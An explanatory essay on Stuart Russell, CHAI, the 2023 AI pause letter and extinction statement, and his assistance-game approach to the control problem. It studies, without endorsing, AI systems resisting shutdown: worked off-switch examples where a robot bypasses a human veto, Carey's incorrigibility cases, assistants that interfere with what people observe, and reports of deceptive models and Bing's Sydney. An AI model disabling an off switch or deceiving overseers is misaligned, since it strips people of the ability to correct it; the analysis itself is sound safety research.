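# Stuart Russell, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the two AI risk statements of 2023

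## Russell's post at Berkeley and what the two statements say

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI) and directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose members study how to build AI systems that do what people want. In 2023 Russell signed two public statements on the dangers of AI. The pause letter, an open letter from March, urged AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The extinction statement, from May, was a single sentence that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both signatures reflect an argument Russell had been making for years about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Since 2023 he has turned that argument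 into proposals for regulation.

### Career

Russell graduated in physics from Oxford in 1982, earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in 1986, and then joined the Berkeley faculty, where he has remained. CHAI's *Our People* lists research interests across much of the field, including machine learning, probabilistic reasoning, planning and computer vision. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which is used by more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries, according to a Cambridge biography, the Bennett School's *Stuart Russell*. Much of Russell's influence as a signatory comes from the book. Norvig also signed the extinction statement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described the pair simply as having written the standard textbook.

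He has also won both main research awards of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, the early-career one in 1995 and the senior one in 2022. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave him its $25,000 award for AI that benefits humanity, citing "his leadership in creating the field of AI safety" (reprinted in AIhub's *Stuart J. Russell wins 2025 AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

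Russell's other work, according to the Bennett School biography, includes developing a seismic monitoring system for the nuclear-test-ban treaty and campaigning to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. So he had some experience of arms control well before the 2023 statement that compared AI risk with nuclear war.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

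Berkeley launched CHAI in the last days of August 2016; CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) bears the date 29 August. The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation that counts advanced AI among the global catastrophic risks it works on. It recommended $5,555,550 over five years. Russell led the centre with seven co-investigators and collaborators:

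- from Berkeley, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, both computer scientists, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths
- from Cornell, the computer scientists Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern
- from the University of Michigan, the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI because it wanted to make AI safety a normal academic subject. It thought a well-funded centre at a major university would help, partly by giving interested students somewhere to go. It also wanted to back Russell himself, who seemed to its staff more focused on the risks of advanced AI "than any comparably senior, mainstream academic of whom we are aware". The staff gave a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers.

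Russell estimated that the centre could use $1.5 million to $2 million in the first year and roughly $7 million a year later on, but the first grant averaged about $1.1 million a year. At the time, he also had research money of about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy understood that most of this money was already committed.

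Two further grants followed. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, a figure revised in April 2024. The three grants total about $17.7 million. The centre has depended heavily on a funder that was already worried about advanced AI when it made the first grant.

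The money was to fund research centred on value alignment, the problem of getting a machine's goals to match human ones. One of the main tools was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a score and the machine learns by trial and error how to earn a high one. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine infers from a person's behaviour what that person seems to be trying to achieve. People are inconsistent and have limited time to think, so their behaviour is an imperfect guide to what they want. Open Philanthropy listed that difficulty among CHAI's likely topics, along with how a machine should handle goals that rest on loosely defined words such as "health" and "death".

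The centre's interests have since broadened. CHAI's staff list includes Jonathan Stray, who works on the recommender systems that choose people's news, and Brian Judge, a political scientist who studies AI governance. Michael Cohen, a postdoc under Russell, has studied the conditions under which an AI system that plans far ahead would escape human control, and has also worked on regulation to prevent extinction. Mark Nitzberg, who previously ran computer-vision products at an Amazon subsidiary, is executive director, and Sarah Otis is assistant director. All of the founding group except Halpern are still listed as faculty, though Griffiths has moved to Princeton. The newer faculty are the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and two Berkeley computer scientists, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang. The list is only a rough guide, because Lombrozo's entry still lists her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

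### Other posts, and the link to the pause letter

Russell has also directed Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public since 2022. He is the founding president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a Paris-based non-profit established in 2024. The association publishes policy positions on matters such as standards and international cooperation. Nitzberg is also its interim executive director.

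Russell has also had ties to the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and its co-founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. When CHAI opened, Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that Russell sat on the institute's Science Advisory Board, and quoted him saying that the institute had funded the group's earlier work. It is unclear whether he still advises the institute. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* now lists directors and staff but no advisory board, and does not include Russell.

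Russell was also one of the outside experts whom Future of Life Institute staff consulted when they wrote the letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) names him and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal. Other signatories learned of the letter only when someone asked them to sign. The institute did not disclose how much of the wording is Russell's, but it is reasonable to hold him to the text more closely than someone who only signed it.

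### GPT-4, language models and AGI

GPT-4 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on enormous amounts of human text. During training, the network processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further, often using people's ratings of its answers, to make it an assistant that responds to requests. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so its developers find out what it can do largely by testing it.

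OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about two weeks before the pause letter became public. The company published a technical report on the model's abilities and a "system card" on its risks. The report left out details of the model itself, which Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, called a departure from the norm. In a case from the system card that became well known, GPT-4 could, with suitable prompting, trick a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep bots out.

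Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machines that match or exceed people in every relevant intellectual task. The term describes a level of ability, not a method of reaching it, so LLMs might or might not lead to AGI. The pause letter said that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", but it did not describe GPT-4 as AGI. In its answers to questions, the institute added that it assumed AGI was possible and would come sooner than many had expected. Several companies building LLMs had made AGI their stated goal.

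### The two texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) contains the full text of the letter. The extinction statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety |
| Date | Bears 22 March 2023; public by 29 March | 30 May 2023 |
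| Length | Seven paragraphs, with notes | One sentence |
| Who should act | All AI labs, or governments if the labs do not | Nobody in particular |
| Act requested | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | None |
| Time limit | At least six months, starting at once | None |
| Early signatures | Over 1,100 | Over 300 |

The letter's demand was narrower than its title suggests. Only the largest new training runs would stop, which very few companies were doing at the time. Other work on AI could continue, as could the use of models already on the market. The pause had to be "public and verifiable" and include every key actor, and if the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, enforced by outside auditors and strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

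The letter did not specify exactly which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute later suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power and pausing runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure.

A longer list of requests was for policymakers. It covered new regulators for AI, tracking of powerful systems and the large computing clusters that train them, marking of AI-generated content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The institute conceded that none of this could happen in six months, but it hoped the pause would build the political will. The letter's notes mention human cloning and changes to the human germline, among others, as precedents for stopping a technology. The works they cite include Russell's 2019 book, *Human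 Compatible*.

The extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." According to its preamble, the statement is short because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to open up discussion and let those who shared the concern see how many others did.

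### Dates and signatures

The letter is dated 22 March, about a week before its release. Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, when it already had over 1,100 names, and *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, says he signed the same day. The Future of Life Institute had meant to hold the text back until it was ready, but somebody shared it on social media too soon.

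Before the institute was ready to publish widely, that leak let people maliciously add the names of individuals who had never signed. The institute said it then improved its process, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list. The totals are also hard to reconcile. Akhil's newsletter of 31 March lists Russell among the signatories and gives a figure of over 30,000 others, two days after Fortune reported 1,100. Perhaps the larger number included names that nobody had yet checked. By August 2026 the count stood at 31,810. The institute's early breakdown included more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors.

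The Center for AI Safety collected signatures on a smaller scale and more carefully, confirming each signatory by email or personal contact. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 on the day of release. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft executives signed, but Meta's leaders did not. Scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology also signed, as did several AI professors from Chinese universities. Russell signed too, along with Dragan, one of CHAI's founding investigators.

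### What a signature commits someone to

People who signed the pause letter publicly called on a handful of companies to stop a particular kind of work immediately, and on governments to step in if the companies refused. The request was specific enough that anyone could check six months later whether the pause had happened. The institute did say that not all signatories agreed with the letter completely.

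Yet people could sign the letter without believing that AI might kill everyone. The word "extinction" does not appear in its seven paragraphs. Two of its questions are whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us and whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". But the first two are about propaganda and the automation of jobs, and a person could have signed because of those alone.

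By contrast, a signatory of the extinction statement only has to accept that extinction from AI is a real enough possibility to deserve the world's attention. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred can sign it, and so can someone who thinks catastrophe more likely than not. It also proposes no remedy. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said in the press release that the danger called for the same level of effort as preventing nuclear war, but the signatories endorsed only the statement itself.

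A person could therefore sign either text and reject the other. An economist alarmed about jobs might want the pause but find talk of extinction far-fetched. A researcher might take extinction seriously but think a six-month halt useless, or even harmful if only the careful labs stopped. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei ran the kind of companies the pause was meant to stop, yet they could sign the May statement without changing their training plans.

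## The problem of control and Russell's proposed solution

Russell (2019) published the argument behind both signatures in *Human Compatible*, four years before either statement. He asks how people can permanently keep power over machines more powerful than themselves, which he calls the problem of control. He argues that AI researchers have been building the wrong kind of machine, and proposes a kind that would serve people's preferences without starting from a definitive list of them.

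### Why better machines could make things worse

People dominate other species because of their intelligence. Russell illustrates this with gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago. Gorillas now have no future beyond what people allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world containing machines much more intelligent than they are.

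That matters only if such machines are possible. In 2019 Russell thought that several breakthroughs were still missing and that success in the next few years was quite unlikely, but he also thought it foolish to bet on failure. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read the report the next morning, went for a walk and came up with the neutron chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust experts who rule out superhuman AI, though it is not evidence that superhuman AI will arrive.

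Russell argues that machines could come into conflict with people because of what he calls the standard model of AI, not because of intelligence alone. In this model, people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works well for chess, where the objective is simple and complete. It also works tolerably for weak machines, because an engineer who gets the objective wrong can switch the machine off, correct the mistake and try again.

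People rarely manage to state everything they care about. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food, drink and family turned to gold too. Russell's modern version is a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible, which drives there at 180 miles per hour. If the owner adds a speed limit, the car swerves through traffic instead. A far more capable system told to cure cancer quickly might induce tumours in every living person, because that would be the fastest way to run the trials. In each case the objective omits something people care about, and the machine sacrifices it for a small gain in what the objective mentions.

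By then, people may be unable to switch the machine off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine can't deliver coffee if someone turns it off, so a sufficiently good plan for fetching coffee includes keeping the switch out of reach, even if the machine has no survival instinct. By the same logic, money and computing power are useful for almost any goal.

Together these premises imply that a machine with the wrong objective becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Russell summarizes this in lecture slides as "The better the AI, the worse the outcome!"

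The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected in 2019 that a machine with general intelligence would have enough common sense to avoid such absurdities. Today's chatbots usually interpret requests sensibly, which lends her objection some support. But a machine can predict that people will hate a plan and still carry it out if its objective gives their reaction no weight. Russell's argument therefore still applies to any machine that pursues a fixed objective, though it is less clear that it applies to large language models. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) said that these models do not optimise a fixed objective, and argued that they instead pick up human goals by imitating people.

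### Three principles

In the book Russell rejected a ban on AI research as unlikely and hard to enforce, so he looked for a different design. He gave developers three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its evidence about them comes, ultimately, from human behaviour.

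"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Russell asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a whole life they might lead, and choosing which life they would prefer. The machine does not take on the preferences it learns. A household robot that sees its owner drink coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for the owner rather than to want coffee itself.

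The second principle is the main departure from earlier AI research. Researchers had dealt with uncertainty about the state of the world since the 1980s, but almost all of them treated the objective as known. The mathematical justification was that a machine that can never learn more about its objective can act on the average of the possibilities, so its uncertainty makes no difference. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out that this reasoning fails once the machine can receive new evidence about its objective. Such evidence could be a person reaching for the off switch, or King Midas's horror when his dinner turns to gold. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that a robot of the new kind would have spoken up earlier, and suggested that Midas wanted only a few choice objects turned to gold.

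### Assistance games

The mathematical version came before the book. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper Russell co-wrote, defined a game between a person and a robot. Russell now calls it an assistance game. It has these parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the robot
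- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ), the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ after both have acted in state *s*
- Θ, the possible values of a parameter θ that encodes the person's preferences
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- *P*₀(*s*, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each value of θ
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count

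At the start, θ is drawn at random, and only the person sees it. At every step both players observe the state of the world, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward, discounted by γ. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that the big difference between the two players is what they know.

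Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behaviour. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't allow for teaching, since it assumes that the person acts as if the robot were not there. But a person who simply makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot less than one who slows down and shows it where the spare supplies are.

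An office-supplies example shows the difference in numbers. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. In slides by Russell (2019), the person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would take that as a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, giving up two cents, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is $51.00.

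The same calculation shows when the person should switch to making only staples. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92 times the value of one staple, while the mixed option is always worth $51. The person should therefore switch when a staple is worth more than about 55.4 cents, which matches the figure in the book. The robot never learns the exact values, but it acts as it would if it knew them.

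Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that computing the best joint strategy reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker. The robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, not the whole history of play. This makes the problem much easier than most cooperative games with hidden information, though it can still be very hard for a computer to solve.

### The off switch

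Russell considers the off switch the core of the control problem, and the book illustrates it with a small example. Robbie, a robot assistant, could book an expensive hotel for its owner, Harriet. It estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60.

| Robbie's choice | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | Harriet gets the hotel, good or bad | 10 |
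| Switch itself off | No booking | 0 |
| Explain the plan and wait | Harriet allows it if its value is positive and otherwise switches Robbie off | 18 |

The last figure comes from a 60% chance that Harriet approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance of getting 0. Harriet's veto removes only the bad outcomes, so Robbie does better by leaving the switch alone.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the general result. If the person never makes mistakes, the robot's gain from waiting is the smaller of two numbers: the chance that the plan is good times its average benefit, and the chance that it is bad times its average harm. In the hotel example these are 0.6 × 30 = 18 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the gain is 8, which matches the gap between waiting and booking at once. The gain is positive whenever the robot gives some probability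 to both good and bad outcomes, and zero when it is certain of either.

The result depends on Harriet's choice being informative. If the off switch worked at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

### When the person makes mistakes

Real people make mistakes, and the book says this makes the robot less inclined to defer. It gives no figures, but the hotel example can illustrate the effect. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong call with probability *p*, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − *p*) − 8*p*, or 18 − 26*p*. This exceeds 10, the value of booking immediately, only if *p* is below about 0.31. If Harriet is wrong a third of the time, Robbie should bypass the switch and book the hotel.

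The margin for error shrinks quickly as the robot grows more confident. If Robbie's estimate shifts up by 30, so that it runs from −10 to +90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 40.5 − 41*p*. Robbie then does better by ignoring the veto if Harriet is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. They also assumed that the robot's estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then σ² × *E*[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*), where π′ measures how sharply the person's chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty favours waiting, provided the person is more likely to approve plans that are better for them. A strong prior view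 that the plan is good or bad reduces the gain from waiting.

Russell thinks this is right, since a self-driving car should not let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the motorway. But he worries about a machine far more capable than any adult. Such a machine might rate adult judgement about as reliable as we rate a toddler's. Under the theorem, it would then have no reason to defer unless it was also very unsure what people wanted.

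Designers cannot fix this simply by making the robot more uncertain. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more deferential but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. In the model, the off switch is also the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. The paper acknowledges that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

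### Wrong starting assumptions

A robot can also become certain of something false. If Robbie begins by ruling out any value for paperclips below 25 cents, and Harriet values them at 12 cents, more evidence will not correct the error. Robbie will become more confident that the answer is 25 cents, and will then behave like a standard-model machine with the wrong objective. In a more serious example from the book, a robot managing the climate knows that people care about sea level, temperature and rainfall, but not that they care about the colour of the sky. It turns the sky orange to improve the other three slightly.

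Ryan Carey formalized this objection in a 2018 paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. He constructed cases in which the robot lost its incentive to obey a shutdown command because its programmers had made errors in specifying the range of possible rewards. He argued that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified part of the system being correct, rather than on a correct model of everything people might want.

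Russell replies that designers should never rule out any logically possible preference, and should let the robot infer that something unknown matters when a person's choices otherwise make no sense. He admits in the book that he knew of no working robot that did this. I find Carey's objection stronger than the reply, because an off switch is most valuable when the designers have made a mistake, and in this scheme such a mistake can disable it.

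Human error also makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. A traveller who accepts a window seat may like windows, or may not have noticed that an aisle seat was free. To tell these apart, the robot needs a model of human error, which can itself be wrong. In the 2024 talk, Russell still listed the irrationality of real people among the problems to solve.

### Many people, and preferences that change

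The basic game has only one person. With more people, the robot has to weigh their competing wishes, and Russell shows that the simple rules fail. A robot loyal only to its owner, Harriet, might delay another person's plane to free up her evening. Making Harriet liable for the damage would mainly reward robots that avoid detection. But a robot that counts everyone equally might leave Harriet without dinner to help people in Somalia, so nobody would buy one.

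Russell starts by giving everyone equal weight. He draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who proved that under fairly weak assumptions an agent acting for a group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The proof requires the members to hold the same beliefs about the world. If their beliefs differ, according to work by Russell, Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai, the weights must shift over time towards the people whose predictions come true, which is a problem for anyone who wants equal treatment.

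Russell also follows Harsanyi in giving no weight to the pleasure some people take in others' suffering. Most people would agree, but the choice is still a moral judgement by the designers, and Russell says elsewhere in the book that he does not want to install his own values in machines. He presents these questions as unfinished work.

Another problem is that a machine can change people's preferences. A machine that follows the first principle tries to satisfy preferences, and it could do so by making people easier to satisfy. Russell argues that social media algorithms already do something similar, by shifting users towards views that make their clicks more predictable. His essay lists as open questions how to act for someone whose preferences change over time and how to remove the machine's incentive to change them. In 2024 he reported some progress on understanding the problem, but no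 solution.

### Tests so far

For years researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings. In a 2025 paper, *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, tried a more complex one. Their assistant helps a player build a structure in the block-building game Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals the player has in mind. They adapted AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, by adding a neural network that predicts the player's actions and the rewards. The assistant did better than others trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

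This is good evidence that the mathematics can scale beyond the paperclip example. It is weaker evidence about control, because helping someone build a house in Minecraft does not test whether a highly capable machine would disable its off switch.

Other work drops the assumption that both players can see everything. Russell said in 2024 that the robot in this game does not hide a mess instead of cleaning it up, but that other failures do occur. In a paper that year on partially observable assistance games, Scott Emmons, Russell and colleagues proved that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the person can see, even when the person plays perfectly. When people judge only by immediate results, the assistant may also interfere to learn their preferences, though that incentive disappears if they can tell it what they prefer. So a machine that solves the game exactly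 may still do things that look like deception.

In the 2024 talk, Russell said that assistance games were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT or Gemini.

### Why Russell regrets the word "alignment"

In October 2026 Russell gave The Information an interview headlined *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. OpenAI had just scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell said.

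According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the interview, *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said he had first used the term "alignment" for AI goals in 2014 and now regretted it. He said people had come to think that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he called unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers could align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

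This is consistent with the book, which already described putting the right values into a machine as the mistake to avoid, although the 2016 paper had offered assistance games as a formal definition of the "value alignment problem". A machine that knew exactly what people wanted would be a standard-model machine with a perfect objective, and Russell's case rests on the claim that people cannot write such an objective. In his alternative, the machine must stay unsure of what people want and keep learning from them, which also gives it a reason to accept being switched off.

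Under Russell's design, developers would still have to get the first principle right in advance and give the machine starting assumptions broad enough to include what people actually want. If they instead trained it to earn people's approval, it could have a strong incentive to deceive them even if it were very uncertain about their preferences.

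## Why Russell signed both statements

Russell signed the pause letter mainly because of chatbots that already existed. Companies had given hundreds of millions of people access to systems that nobody understood, and governments had no rules ready for these systems. His reasons for signing the extinction statement concern machines that nobody has built yet and are closer to the argument of *Human Compatible*.

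### The case for a pause

Russell defended the pause letter in the Guardian on 2 April 2023. He argued that governments must step in if big technology companies refuse to see the risks, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023).

He gave fuller reasons on the radio that week, in Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023). He called LLMs "enormous black boxes" and said that nobody could guarantee they would behave safely. His example was a Belgian man who had reportedly killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. Developers could only correct such behaviour by rating answers, which Russell compared to telling a dog "good dog" or "bad dog". OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 did 29% better than its predecessor on sensitive requests, which he thought was nowhere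 near enough. OpenAI also claimed an 82% drop in answers to requests it disallowed outright, which he did not mention. Russell wanted companies to take sensible precautions before releasing a system to millions of people, and he called this "the real reason" for requesting a moratorium.

His other reason was to give regulation time to catch up. Technology was moving fast and governments slowly, he told the World Economic Forum's podcast, and the letter asked for a pause on stronger models, which people had misread as a ban on AI research. He was not too worried about GPT-4 going rogue, because it seemed bad at long-term planning. He worried more about misuse. Someone could have the model read a person's social media posts and write an article designed to weaken that person's support for Ukraine. The model could do the same for a million people in a morning, and the articles would only have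 to work 10% of the time.

He also thought that delay would make regulation harder. In 1975 the biologist Paul Berg helped organise the Asilomar conference, which drew up safety guidelines for genetic engineering. Russell cited Berg's later conclusion that once commercial interests dominate such a conversation, it is too late.

### Why a language model might have goals

Russell also suspected that LLMs were acquiring goals of their own. People choose their words for a purpose, such as winning an election or persuading someone to marry them, and developers train an LLM to reproduce those choices. A system with the same purposes would be good at this, so Russell thought it reasonable to assume that training creates such purposes in the network.

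In written testimony for a Senate hearing in July, Russell compared these goals to languages (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023). A multilingual model learns to keep its languages apart even though its training text mixes them. It might likewise learn separate "modes" for separate purposes, and something in a conversation could switch one on. The same model might then persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

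His main example was Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 inside Microsoft's Bing search engine. In a long conversation with the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, Sydney declared its love and urged him to leave his wife. When Roose asked for advice on buying a rake, Sydney gave it, then resumed talking about his marriage. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts and then wiping the context.

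Russell admitted that other explanations were possible. A model trained on thousands of love letters can continue one without having a goal that outlasts the conversation. Microsoft's remedy also suggests that the obsession depended on the text of that conversation. This fits the idea of modes, but it is weak evidence for the kind of goal that most stories about machines taking over require, one that lasts and that a model would pursue across many tasks.

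The argument does show why imitation is a poor substitute for the design Russell wants. A machine that imitates coffee drinkers might learn to want coffee for itself, unlike the household robot in his book. He told the senators that an LLM might properly pursue human-like goals on people's behalf, but not on its own behalf. He considered LLMs worse in one respect than standard-model machines, because people at least know what objectives they gave those machines. Developers have since begun to rely heavily on reinforcement learning as well, rewarding models for completing tasks, so the older problem of badly chosen objectives applies to current systems too.

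### The case for the extinction statement

Russell explained in several interviews why he signed the March statement. His Senate testimony is the best guide to why he signed the extinction statement in May, although he quoted the statement there without giving his reasons. He quoted it just after Alan Turing's 1951 warning that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell compared humanity's response to sending an out-of-office reply to aliens who had emailed to say they would arrive in 50 years. He then noted that all three witnesses at the hearing had signed the extinction statement.

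Russell told the senators that if developers build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, the possible results include extinction, but he gave no probability. He described the same danger as in his book, a capable machine with the wrong objective. He added that such a machine would not need a body, since AI systems could already send email, order synthetic DNA and hire people.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war was also a claim about priorities. In a CNN interview the day after the statement came out, Russell cited estimates that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on AI that starts out unsure of its objective. Tens of billions of dollars were going into the older approach.

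This is consistent with what he told Science Friday in April: current systems did not pose a risk of extinction, as far as anyone knew, but dangerous ones seemed closer than they had a few years earlier. In 2019 he had put superintelligent AI roughly eighty years away, in a passage the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *Russell’s Human Compatible*. By July 2023 every AI researcher Russell had spoken to in the past year thought AGI was much closer than previously estimated.

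### Why pause if scaling would not produce AGI?

Russell told the senators that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough to turn LLMs into AGI, and that several conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. He said AI systems needed a consistent internal model of the world, a way to accumulate knowledge, and a way to plan and manage their activity over long periods. He described LLMs as one piece of a jigsaw puzzle whose shape nobody knew.

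Russell still wanted to stop companies from training larger LLMs because, he said, nobody can predict when the missing pieces will be found. He retold the story of Rutherford and Szilard, and said it was better to prepare too early than too late. Several groups were already trying to add planning and memory to these models, and Google hoped to combine LLMs with reinforcement learning in its Gemini project.

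This is a good argument for preparing, but a weaker one for the pause the letter proposed. If the missing pieces are ideas, researchers could find them while working with models no larger than GPT-4, which the letter allowed. The pause makes more sense as a response to the problem Russell emphasised in April, that companies were releasing increasingly powerful systems without knowing how they worked.

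### Did a pause contradict his book?

In *Human Compatible*, Russell rejected a ban on AI research as a whole, partly because we do not know in advance "which ideas and equations to ban". He also thought it would mean giving up a chance to build a far better civilisation.

A six-month pause on the largest training runs is quite different. Such runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which a regulator could count, unlike ideas. A six-month delay would also have sacrificed few benefits. Russell made a similar distinction in Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter* (2023), where he said he was not asking for the AI revolution to stop.

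One part of the book's objection still holds. Russell conceded in the testimony that nobody could define the class of systems whose further development might lead to an existential risk. "More powerful than GPT-4" was a rough substitute for that definition.

### Objections to the statements

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had called language models "stochastic parrots" in an earlier paper, published a reply to the pause letter within days. They argued that it drew attention to imagined future minds and away from harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and using people's data without consent. This criticism is only partly fair to Russell. He spoke mostly about present harm in his radio interview, and in his testimony he discussed bias, manipulation, disinformation and jobs before turning to AGI. But he also signed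 the extinction statement, which mentions none of these.

Other critics thought the warnings helped the companies. The journalist Brian Merchant argued in the Los Angeles Times that talk of AI's terrifying power was good marketing for the businesses selling it. Russell was unflattering about LLMs when he told CNN that a company could use one anywhere it currently employed "a psychotic 6 year old who lives in a fantasy world". But he also relied on a paper by Microsoft researchers that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, and called their finding "pretty shocking". The critics had a point, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and was already selling products built on the model.

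Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, said that only government intervention could realistically stop every team from scaling up LLMs, and that such intervention would be terrible policy. When Science Friday's host asked about rogue developers, Russell pointed to the handful of companies that make the necessary hardware. He said they had already agreed worldwide to build copy protection into their products, so perhaps they could build chips that would not run programs without a safety certificate. Such chips might help over many years, but nobody could have designed and installed them during a six-month pause.

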